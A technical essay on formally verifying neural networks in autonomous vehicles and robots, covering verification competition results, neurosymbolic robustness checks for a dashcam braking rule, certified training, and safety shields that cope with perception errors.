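Size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which makes the region much smaller than when all 150,528 values can vary. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers, and more than a third of their problems remained open. They are not accurate networks either, since they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200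 transformer problems. That is hard to cross-check, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and the judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.)

The traffic-sign networks are the closest to the driving examples. Most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, most of which turned out to be false. Results were better for an object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. It is a cut-down version of a well-known design, with a much smaller network at its core. The winning tool proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one of the detector's boxes would still find the object. Vision-language-action models typically have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

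Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The judges marked one of the winner's answers as incorrect, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the numbers in a network, and not all in the same way. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

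### Stable answers and correct answers

Engineers can write precise properties for the aircraft networks because the five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. A property can name a range of states and the advice that the network must or must not give there. Nobody can do the same for "this image contains a pedestrian", because there is no known formula over pixel values that is true for all images with pedestrians and false for all others, and such a formula would make the network unnecessary.

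Verifiers therefore start from an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in a small region around it. If the label is right and the network agrees with it, the answer is also correct throughout that region. The proof doesn't cover the next image from the camera unless that image falls inside the region.

Pixel values usually come in 256 levels, and a common choice of ε lets each value move one level up or down. For an image with 3,072 values, this region contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images, which all look the same to a person. If the original image shows a pedestrian, none of the others shows that pedestrian one step further to the left, because even a one-pixel shift can change the values along the edge of a dark coat by a hundred levels.

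Some benchmarks try to describe real-world changes. MetaRoom, for example, covers what an indoor robot's camera sees when the camera moves slightly. The winner solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. But the camera's rotations are only 0.00025 degrees, and its shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

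Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate matches the requested distance, which has a clear meaning, and the verifier has to search only five dimensions. The winning verifier proved the property in eight of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can draw, so applying them to a real road requires assuming that the generator can draw everything the camera might see. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) says more generally that guarantees for networks often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

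### Adding rules to the network

Symbolic rules seem to offer a way around the missing formula, because "if there is a red light, brake" is easy to write once "red light" is a symbol. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025), whose team overlaps with NeSyA's, studies how to verify a network and its rules together.

Their main example has two networks that look at the same dashcam image. One estimates whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front. The other chooses between accelerating and braking. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of accelerating and braking. The rules hold whenever the car brakes, and also when it accelerates with neither obstacle present. The probability that they hold is therefore

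p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car),

where each word stands for the probability that a network assigns to that symbol. This is the weighted model count of the rules. The system counts as robust on an image if p stays above 0.5 for every image within ε.

Once a verifier has found a range for each probability the network outputs, it must still find the smallest and largest p that those ranges allow. p is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so its extremes occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n symbols there are 2ⁿ such combinations, and evaluating p at each one requires a weighted model count, which can be hard. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as searching exponentially many candidates when checking each one requires a difficult count.

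Their conclusion is correct, but their argument only describes the work an exhaustive search would have to do and doesn't show that every other method needs as long. If some symbols can have any probability from 0 to 1 and the others are fixed at one half, finding the largest p means choosing values for the free symbols that let the most assignments of the others satisfy the rules. The corresponding yes-or-no problem, E-MAJSAT, is known to be complete for this class.

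Compiling the rules into a circuit beforehand, as NeSyA does, handles the counting, but the search over combinations is still NP-hard for each image. *DPNL* (2026) reduces the counting differently, with an algorithm that can stop early and still give certified bounds on p. Those bounds apply to one fixed set of symbol probabilities, so they don't cover changes to the image.

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by using bound propagation for the rules as well. A compiled circuit is just arithmetic, so a program can attach it to the networks as extra layers. An existing verifier then propagates the pixel ranges through the combined system to p.

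### The braking rule with ranges

Suppose that, for all images within ε, the networks' outputs stay within these ranges:

| Symbol | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| car | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| accelerate | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Interval propagation takes the worst value of each symbol separately, which gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.612 and an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.984. But the second network's probabilities for braking and accelerating must add up to 1, so *accelerate* is always 1 − *brake*. The lower bound uses values that add up to 0.7, and the upper bound uses values that add up to 1.3. With this constraint, the minimum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.648 and the maximum is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.921.

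The looser range is sound, and it does no harm here because both minimums are well above 0.5. It would matter if the networks were less certain. If *brake* could fall to 0.45 and *accelerate* correspondingly rise to 0.55, the true minimum would be 0.516, but the loose bound would be 0.462, so the verifier would fail to prove that a robust case is robust.

The looseness depends on how the formula is written. Substituting 1 − *brake* for *accelerate* and rearranging gives

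p = 1 − (1 − brake) × (1 − (1 − red) × (1 − car)).

Each symbol now appears only once, and interval propagation gives exactly 0.648 and 0.921. Rearranging a formula by hand works for a rule with four symbols, but larger rule sets may have no version in which every symbol appears once. Neural networks can also become harder to verify when they are rewritten without changing the function they compute, as in Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks.

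Even the range 0.648 to 0.921 can be wider than necessary, because it covers the case where *red* and *brake* are both at their lowest on the same image. A change that makes a red light harder to see may affect *brake* differently. Calculating each range separately loses how the two are related, but linear bounds carried from the pixels to p can keep some of it.

### Results on digits and dashcam images

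Manginas and colleagues first measured how much accuracy they lose by using bound propagation for the rules. Their system read between two and six handwritten digits and computed the sum. The network for reading digits stayed the same, but the rules grew quickly, since two digits can add up to 17 in two ways and five digits in 4,335. The comparison method used the same interval bounds for the network, but an exact solver for the rules. With ε at 0.001, each method verified the following share of test sums:

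| Digits | Bounds throughout | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The faster method's results are only slightly worse than the exact solver's, though the gap begins to grow at five digits. With ε at 0.01, the exact solver didn't verify a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 threads and the faster method used one. A third tool, Marabou, which checks networks exactly, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone, without any rules.

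Most of the decline down the table comes from the network. If 95.2 per cent of single digits are verifiable, and a sum is verifiable only when all its digits are, the expected shares of verifiable sums are 90.6, 86.2, 82.1 and 78.1 per cent. The exact solver's results were almost identical. Changing any one digit changes the sum, but under other rules an input can change without affecting the result. If a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network detects a pedestrian with certainty, *red light* can vary freely without changing the decision. With a rule like that, the final decision can be easier to verify than the individual symbols.

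The second test used the braking rule and ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 dashcam videos. The researchers selected 3,143 frames in which the driver had followed the rule and trained the two six-layer networks on 80 per cent of them. The networks were 97.2 and 96.3 per cent accurate on the remaining frames. Each frame had 240 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 input values, and verifying each frame took about 0.09 seconds.

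The paper doesn't state how it scales pixel values, so the table assumes the common scale from 0 to 1, on which each step between the 256 brightness levels is 1/255, or about 0.004.

| ε | Share of one brightness level | Frames verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/390 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 1/78 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 1/39 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0% |

The largest ε is only a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. If the networks read such files directly, each region contains only one storable image, the original, and running the networks on that image would be enough to check it. Shrinking a larger video frame can produce values between those a file can store, so a few other real images may fall inside the larger regions. On other common pixel scales, such as −1 to 1 or 0 to 255, the same ε would be an even smaller change.

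The zero in the last row means that the bounds were too loose to decide whether the networks fail under such changes. The researchers did not report a search for counterexamples. They used plain interval propagation, the loosest of the three methods in the three-neuron example. The verifiers in the competition regularly handle an ε of 1/255 or more, although on smaller images and often with networks trained to resist such changes. An exact calculation for the rules would not have helped, since the circuit for the braking rule is tiny and an exact solver gave nearly identical results.

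The verifier checks only whether the two networks' outputs agree with each other under the rule, not whether they are correct. Suppose glare hides a red light from both networks, so that *red* and *car* are each 0.02 and *brake* is 0.03. Then p is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, and the rule counts as satisfied while the car drives through the light. A proof of robustness around that image would show that the system makes the same mistake on nearby images.

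### Training networks so that they can be verified

Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and certified training as remedies for future work. Certified training includes the verifier's worst-case bounds in the training loss, so the network learns to keep those bounds tight as well as to give the right answers. They expect this to substantially increase the size of the changes their method can handle.

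The 2026 competition report gives current figures for networks without symbolic rules. These networks classify small photos into ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 200 (Tiny ImageNet). The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Images | ε | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
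| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified training clearly works, because it allows images to be verified at an ε of 2/255, about eight times the size at which no dashcam frame could be verified. However, CIFAR-10 images have only a seventy-fifth as many input values as the dashcam frames, so this comparison overstates the gain. Certified training also lowers accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for certified training at the smaller ε and 57.2 per cent at the larger one. At the larger ε, the network is wrong on about four images in ten, which makes it of little use in a car even if its answers are stable.

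The wide network classifies more images correctly than the standard one, but fewer of its cases were proved robust and more than twice as many timed out. Some of the cases that timed out may well be robust. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's designer, Konstantin Kaulen, that better training has limited practical value if the resulting guarantees can't be proved with a reasonable amount of computation.

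### Programs that contain networks

Many real systems combine neural networks with ordinary code, and a property of the whole program has to connect the two. Vehicle, a language that Matthew Daggitt and colleagues presented in 2024, is designed to express such properties. An engineer uses it to specify the property for both training and verifying the network. A compiler then translates the network, the surrounding program and the property into a single logical problem and passes it to the verifier Marabou.

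Vehicle is partly meant to prevent mistakes in translating between meaningful quantities and network inputs. An engineer thinks in metres, while the network may receive distances scaled to between 0 and 1. If someone converts "closer than ten metres" wrongly when preparing the verifier's input, the proof will be valid but for a different distance. Daggitt and colleagues call this separation the "embedding gap". Vehicle can bridge it where a conversion formula exists, as it does for metres, but no formula converts "pedestrian" into network inputs.

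Manginas and colleagues point out that Vehicle can't verify a system that computes p, because it has no built-in way of reasoning with probabilities, and that it is limited to small networks because it relies on Marabou. They make the same criticisms of a 2022 specification language by Xie and colleagues, in which a property can refer to the inputs and outputs of several networks. In such a language, a second network can supply the missing definition of "pedestrian", but the proof then shows only that the two networks agree, as in the dashcam test.

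The case for symbolic methods is much stronger where no perception is involved. *Position* (2026), a paper about problems such as vehicle routing, argues for using them when constraints are explicit and easy to check, and violations have serious consequences. A torque limit on a screwdriver meets all three conditions, but recognising the screw in a camera image meets only the last.

### Verifying an end-to-end agent

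None of these tools needs symbols inside the agent. One competition benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft directly from camera images. A generator draws the runway view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings, and the property requires the steering output to stay close to a simple formula. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. The generator and controller together have only 203,000 parameters, and the proofs depend on the generator, but they give guarantees for a controller that has no hand-written rules between image and action.

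Similarly, in the dashcam test, the network that chooses between accelerating and braking works directly from the image. The rules only check its choice against the symbols from the other network. Engineers could check an end-to-end driving agent the same way by adding a separate detector for red lights and cars, if the agent is small enough for the verifier.

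## Can a shield keep an agent safe when its perception errs?

A shield checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of the specification. A verifier can find an unsafe input, but it doesn't supply a better action, and it can't handle most large networks. A shield works without changing the network, and the agent can have any size or design because the proof concerns only the shield. But the shield needs the current state of the world as input, and on a robot or in a car that usually comes from a perception network.

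### How a shield decides what to block

In a simple example, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle along a road divided into squares. At each step, the car raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it, then moves forward by as many squares as its new speed. The gap is the number of free squares ahead. Braking as hard as possible from speed v, the car travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 squares before it stops, so it can avoid a crash only if the gap is at least that large. It needs three squares at speed 3 and six at speed 4.

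Suppose the gap is 5 squares and the speed is 3. If the car slows to 2, the gap shrinks to 3, and the car needs only one square to stop. If it keeps speed 3, the gap shrinks to 2, one less than it needs to stop, so it will crash even if it then brakes. A shield therefore forbids keeping speed 3 or speeding up, and allows only braking.

A computer can find these limits without the formula. It starts with all the states in which the car has not crashed, and repeatedly removes those from which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed. The first round removes states such as speed 2 with a gap of 0, from which every action causes a crash. The second round removes speed 3 with a gap of 2, because even braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0. When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning states, and the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the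 car in them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general method for agents that learn by trial and error. The method needs a safety rule in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. It translates both into automata and combines them into a game. At each step the environment picks any event the model allows and the system picks an action. The system wins if it never breaks the rule.

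One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres if no water flowed out. The method derived this limit by planning ahead, since the safety rule specifies no warning level.

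Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one action and that the system never breaks the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The proofs assume that the system starts in a winning state, that the real environment never does anything the model excludes, and that the shield receives the correct description of the current state.

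Their experiments satisfied the last assumption by design. In one, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shield's input came from the car's exact position in the simulator. In another, an agent played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images, but its shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator.

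### The cost of building and running one

The shields in these experiments took two seconds or less to compute. Larger problems can be much harder, partly because the game has a state for every combination of a state in the rule's automaton and one in the environment model. With 100 possible gaps and 10 speeds, the car has 1,000 states. A second car with its own gap and speed would raise that to a million.

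Turning the rule into a controller can also take a lot of computation. For an arbitrary formula of linear temporal logic, the time grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification requires the system to obey certain step-by-step rules and keep returning to certain conditions, provided the environment does the same for its own rules and conditions. Finding a controller then means solving a game between the system and the environment, which takes time polynomial in the number of states, although that number doubles with each added true-or-false variable.

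Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation, because something has to specify which actions are safe in each situation. But the model can be much simpler than the world. In the driving experiment, the shield only needed data on which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels.

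A shield also takes time to run. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to reach a target among obstacles and examined the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs on which each would. In a further test, they collided in 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of cases without a shield and never with one. But consulting the shield at every step multiplied the running time by 31 to 40, though it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. The researchers therefore used the verifier Marabou to find regions of the input space where the network is provably safe, and switched the shield on only outside them. This works for small networks that take a few sensor readings as input, but with camera images it would reach the limits of what verifiers can handle.

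### When the gap is wrong by one

Suppose the car from the earlier example is moving at speed 3 with a gap of 5, but the perception network reads the gap as 6. The shield calculates that keeping speed 3 will leave a gap of 3, which is just enough to stop, so it allows the action. The real gap shrinks to 2, and the car can no longer stop in time. The shield worked as its designers proved it would, but the gap it was given was one square too large.

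If the engineers know that the reading can be off by one, they can make the shield allow only the actions that are safe for every possible gap. When the gap could be 5 or 6, the shield blocks speed 3 and prevents the crash. It also blocks speed 3 when the gap really is 6 and the action would have been safe.

The set of gaps must be large enough to include the true one and small enough to let the car move. Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose the set's size. Suppose the engineers collect 999 images that were not used to train the network, measure the true gap for each, and sort the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th smallest error is one square, then for every new image the system reports all gaps within one square of the reading. A reading of 6 becomes the set {5, 6, 7}.

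This set contains the true gap with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The new image's error brings the total to 1,000 errors. If it is equally likely to have any rank among them, the chance that it is among the 990 smallest is 990 in 1,000. The argument needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. For a classifier, the error is typically 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class.

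The argument requires the new image to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. Driving can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a tenth of the calibration images show rain, and the sets miss the true gap in 10 per cent of those and in none of the others. Overall coverage is 99 per cent, but it is only 90 per cent for a car that spends the day in the rain. A shield can itself cause a similar shift, because it changes the agent's actions and therefore the situations the agent encounters.

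Even with exchangeable images, the 99 per cent guarantee applies to each image separately, and the probability that 20 successive sets all contain the truth is only guaranteed to be at least 80 per cent.

### The conformal shield

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield for agents whose perception can err. They start with a shield for an agent that always knows its true state. For each state and action, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next few steps if the agent takes that action. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a chosen limit λ. The conformal version replaces the single state with a prediction set of possible states and allows only the actions permitted in every state of the set. It doesn't require a model of how the camera produces an image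 or how the network interprets it.

The intended guarantee covers one action at a time. With a probability of at least 99 per cent (or whatever coverage the engineers choose), at least one way of continuing after an allowed action keeps the risk of failure over the next few steps within λ, provided that perception is perfect from then on. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to continue that way.

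Scarbro and colleagues present this guarantee as a goal but don't prove it. It would follow if the calibration images came from the situations that the shielded agent meets. But the first images have to come from an agent without the shield, and adding the shield changes which situations arise. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with data from the shielded agent, but leave open whether this would work.

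The proven guarantee assumes that the agent has perfect perception. If the agent starts safely and always has an allowed action, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 0.1, this limit is 41 per cent after five steps and 96 per cent after 30, so a useful guarantee over a long run needs a much smaller λ.

In the case study, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. A network classifies each camera image into one of five sideways positions and one of three headings, and the agent then steers left, right or straight ahead. The researchers collected 5,500 images and set aside 15 per cent for calibration. They built a probabilistic model of the network's errors from its results on a separate test set, and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps. In the baseline,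 the shield treated the network's top prediction as correct.

Conformal prediction generally made failure less likely than in the baseline. But the agent could now get stuck, meaning that no action was safe for every state in the prediction set. For example, a set might include a position near the left edge, where the aircraft has to steer right, and one near the right edge, where it has to steer left. With 95 per cent coverage, getting stuck was uncommon, and the agent completed its run more often than the baseline in some settings. With 99 or 99.5 per cent coverage, the sets were larger and failures became even rarer. But the agent got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the baseline.

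### Keeping a belief about the state

A prediction set does not record how likely each state is, and it ignores earlier images, even though a car that was six squares from an obstacle a moment ago cannot now be 20 squares away. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses both kinds of information. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the agent sees only indirect signs of the true state.) The shield maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and reading.

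The update requires the network's error rates, which engineers have to estimate from labelled images. If the network correctly reads 80 out of 100 images with a true gap of 6, its true accuracy for that gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 71 and 87 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal calculate such an interval for every combination of true state and reading. Since the rates are uncertain, the shield has to work with a range of beliefs.

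Their worked example has two states, which could stand for gaps of 6 and 5. Suppose the probability of a gap of 6 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network now reads 6. It gives this reading 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the gap is 6, and 20 to 40 per cent of the time when it is 5. The most pessimistic combination gives

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the most optimistic gives 0.87. At speed 3, keeping the same speed is safe only if the gap is 6. The shield uses the pessimistic figure, so it allows the action if the engineers require a probability of at least 0.5 and blocks it if they require 0.6.

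With many states, the exact range of beliefs becomes too complicated to calculate. The shield therefore computes a simpler range that is guaranteed to contain the exact one, much as bound propagation does for the values inside a network. Using the simpler range can block actions unnecessarily, but it never makes an action look safer than it is.

Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the true error rates lie within the intervals, each action the shield allows has at least the required probability β of also being allowed under perfect perception. They also prove that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the smallest probability that an action allowed under perfect perception keeps the system in its safe states. Because the intervals are estimated from labelled images, these guarantees hold with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent.

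This bound shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. Even with γ equal to 1, as in all the paper's experiments, a β of 0.95 guarantees only a 36 per cent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over the same 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and few perception networks support such certainty at every step.

### How well it worked

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. A controller trained without a shield proposed the actions, and the shield replaced any it blocked with a random allowed action. The table shows results for taxiing, with error rates based on a real perception network, and for a robot that must avoid obstacles on a grid of 49 squares while receiving only three different readings. For each shield, the table gives the required probability that led to the fewest failures.

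| Shield based on | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| A single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| The full range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Among the shields that let a fair number of taxiing runs finish, the one that used the full range of beliefs protected the agent best. Its advantage over the shield that used a single belief is about two standard errors. Scarbro and Mangal picked each shield's best setting from nine after seeing the results, which somewhat overstates how well they all perform. An older shield by Carr and colleagues, which records which states are possible but not how likely they are, blocked almost every taxiing run at the first step.

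Still, a quarter of the taxiing runs failed within 20 steps. Perception errors account for all of these failures, because γ is 1 and so no run would have failed with perfect perception. On the obstacle task, only about one run in seven finished safely with the full range of beliefs.

The full calculation was too slow to use in the other two tasks. It wasn't needed for balancing a pole on a cart, because each reading almost determines the state and every shield that could run kept 97 to 99 per cent of runs safe. In the other task, a grid with limited fuel and 344 states, the agent completed about 97 per cent of runs with the simplest shield, which looks only at the latest reading, at a lenient setting. With the sampled version at its safest setting, the agent got stuck in every run.

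Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using its simulated taxiing data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, so only 2 per cent finished. The shield with the full range of beliefs failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. When each shield used the setting that maximised safe finishes, 25 per cent of runs finished safely with the conformal shield and 38 per cent with the single-belief shield. Neither approach is close to acceptable for carrying passengers, and neither is clearly better, because the choice depends on how much worse a crash is than a halt.

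The comparison assumed that the conformal shield's calibration data were representative, so it didn't test what happens when exchangeability fails. In principle, the belief-based shield copes better with one common cause of failure, a change in how often the agent visits each state. Its intervals remain valid after such a change because they describe the network's error rates separately for each true state. However, they would become invalid if something like a dirty lens raised the error rates above the intervals.

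Like NeSyA, the belief calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent over time, which can make it overconfident. Suppose two gap sizes are equally likely at first, and the network reports the larger one 80 per cent of the time when that is the true size and 30 per cent of the time when it is not. One such reading raises the probability of the larger gap to 73 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 95 per cent. But if the same glare causes all three readings, they provide little more evidence than one, and the shield may allow an action that the evidence doesn't justify.

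### Making unsafe actions less likely

The shields so far either allow an action or block it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a softer version. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of safety comes from explicit rules applied to uncertain symbols, so it is a weighted model count like those in NeSyA.

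Suppose the car at speed 3 has a 60 per cent chance of a gap of 6 and a 40 per cent chance of a gap of 5, and the agent would keep its speed with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3. Keeping speed is safe with probability 0.6, and braking is certainly safe. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.42 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.58 and 0.42. The chance of a safe choice rises from 72 to 77 per cent. This method can never lower that chance, because actions with above-average safety always gain probability.

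The calculation is differentiable, so during training the agent can learn through the shield how its choices affect safety. A shield that only overrides actions doesn't provide this signal. The disadvantage is that the method rules out an action only when its probability of being safe is zero. In the example, the car still keeps its speed more often than not, although doing so has a 40 per cent chance of making a crash unavoidable. The method is therefore better suited to training a cautious agent than to guaranteeing that a trained one obeys a rule.

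### Can a shield block everything?

Some shields can leave the agent with no allowed action, as critics of shielding object. The theorem rules this out for Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, since every winning state has at least one allowed action. The taxiing agents got stuck because their shields combine the requirements for several possible states, which can conflict. A limit on risk can also leave an agent stuck, even with perfect perception, because an action with acceptable risk over the next five steps may lead to a state where every action exceeds the limit.

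*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid the problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores unknown territory. The method computes a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot sees a group of obstacles, a program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. It then removes states with no actions left, along with actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has at least one action. The conformal shield also keeps only the actions that suit every possible state, but it doesn't remove dead ends in this way.

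A new obstacle could still come into view and leave the robot in a position where the new shield has no safe action. To prevent this, the shield treats everything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay safely within the area it has already seen. The robot switches to a new shield only when that shield covers its position. Corsi and colleagues prove that some safe action is always available. Preparing the shields took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. A few seconds per step is acceptable for a slow robot but too long for a car.

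The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot detects them correctly within its sensor range. It guarantees a safe action but not a useful one, so a robot that treats all unseen space as blocked might circle forever in the area it has already seen.

When a taxiing aircraft has no allowed action, it can also hand control to a person. Scarbro and colleagues point out that getting stuck can be an early warning that the automatic system has reached its limits. Handing over control is reasonable on a taxiway, where stopping is usually safe, but less so for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

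### Can it make the agent reach its goal?

An ordinary safety shield can't enforce a liveness rule, because there is never a particular action that it must block. But it can enforce a deadline. In the Seaquest experiment, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the shield made it turn back in time.

Georgescu and colleagues offer a partial solution for goals without a deadline. Their shield blocks any action that would let the environment permanently prevent the agent from reaching its goal. As long as the environment behaves as assumed, the goal remains achievable and the agent always has an allowed action. But they state explicitly that the shield doesn't make the agent pursue the goal, so an agent could stay one step away from it for ever.

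Building such a shield can also reveal the assumptions a goal depends on. In one example, a pump has to clear high water from a mine but must stay off when there is methane. If the methane might never clear, no controller can guarantee that the water will eventually go down. The program that solves the game therefore reports that the specification is impossible to meet, until someone adds the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row.

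*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and enforces liveness itself. The method works out which actions make progress towards the goal from each part of the environment. Each time the agent could take one of these actions but doesn't, the shield increases a counter. The higher the counter, the more the shield raises the probability of that action at the next opportunity. The counter returns to zero once the agent takes the action.

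Suppose a robot at a junction turns towards its charging station with probability 0.02 and otherwise keeps working. With an enforcement strength of 0.1, the shield adds 0.1 to the 0.02 for each missed opportunity and rescales the probabilities. After ten misses, the robot turns towards the charger about half the time. Once the probability of continuing to work falls to a chosen threshold, the shield removes that option. With a threshold of 0.1, this happens after 88 misses, or after nine if the strength is 1. An operator can change the strength while the robot is running, for instance when its battery is low.

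Anand and colleagues prove that an agent with this shield satisfies the whole specification, including its liveness part, if it starts in a state from which that is possible. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a low enough strength makes the loss of reward as small as desired. But in practice, a low strength can mean a very long wait for the goal. They demonstrated the shield with a simulated robot on a small grid.

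The method requires a complete map of which states can follow which, though not the probability of each outcome of an action. It also requires the robot's true position at every step. If the perception network mistakes one junction for another, the shield will push the robot towards the turn that would lead to the charger from the other junction.

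## Can a guarantee cover the whole loop of sensing, deciding and moving?

The shields that allowed for perception errors gave their strongest guarantees for one action at a time. Those guarantees don't simply add up to a guarantee for a whole journey, partly because an agent's actions determine what its camera records next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. When the aircraft was within 1.6 metres of the centre line, TaxiNet put it in the correct one of five position bands 84 per cent of the time. When the aircraft was more than 4.8 metres off, TaxiNet was correct for only 25 per cent of images on the left and 36 per cent on the right. The researchers suggest that most of its training images came from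 aircraft following the line, which could explain the drop. One misreading can therefore steer the aircraft further from the line, where another is more likely.

Errors also tend to come in runs, as when the same glare spoils several images in a row.

### Following every state the car could be in

Reachability analysis handles both problems by computing the set of all states the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, instead of simulating a single drive. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no drive can reach one within the time covered.

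Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane, and at each step it corrects half of the offset that its perception network reports:

x′ = x − 0.5 × estimate.

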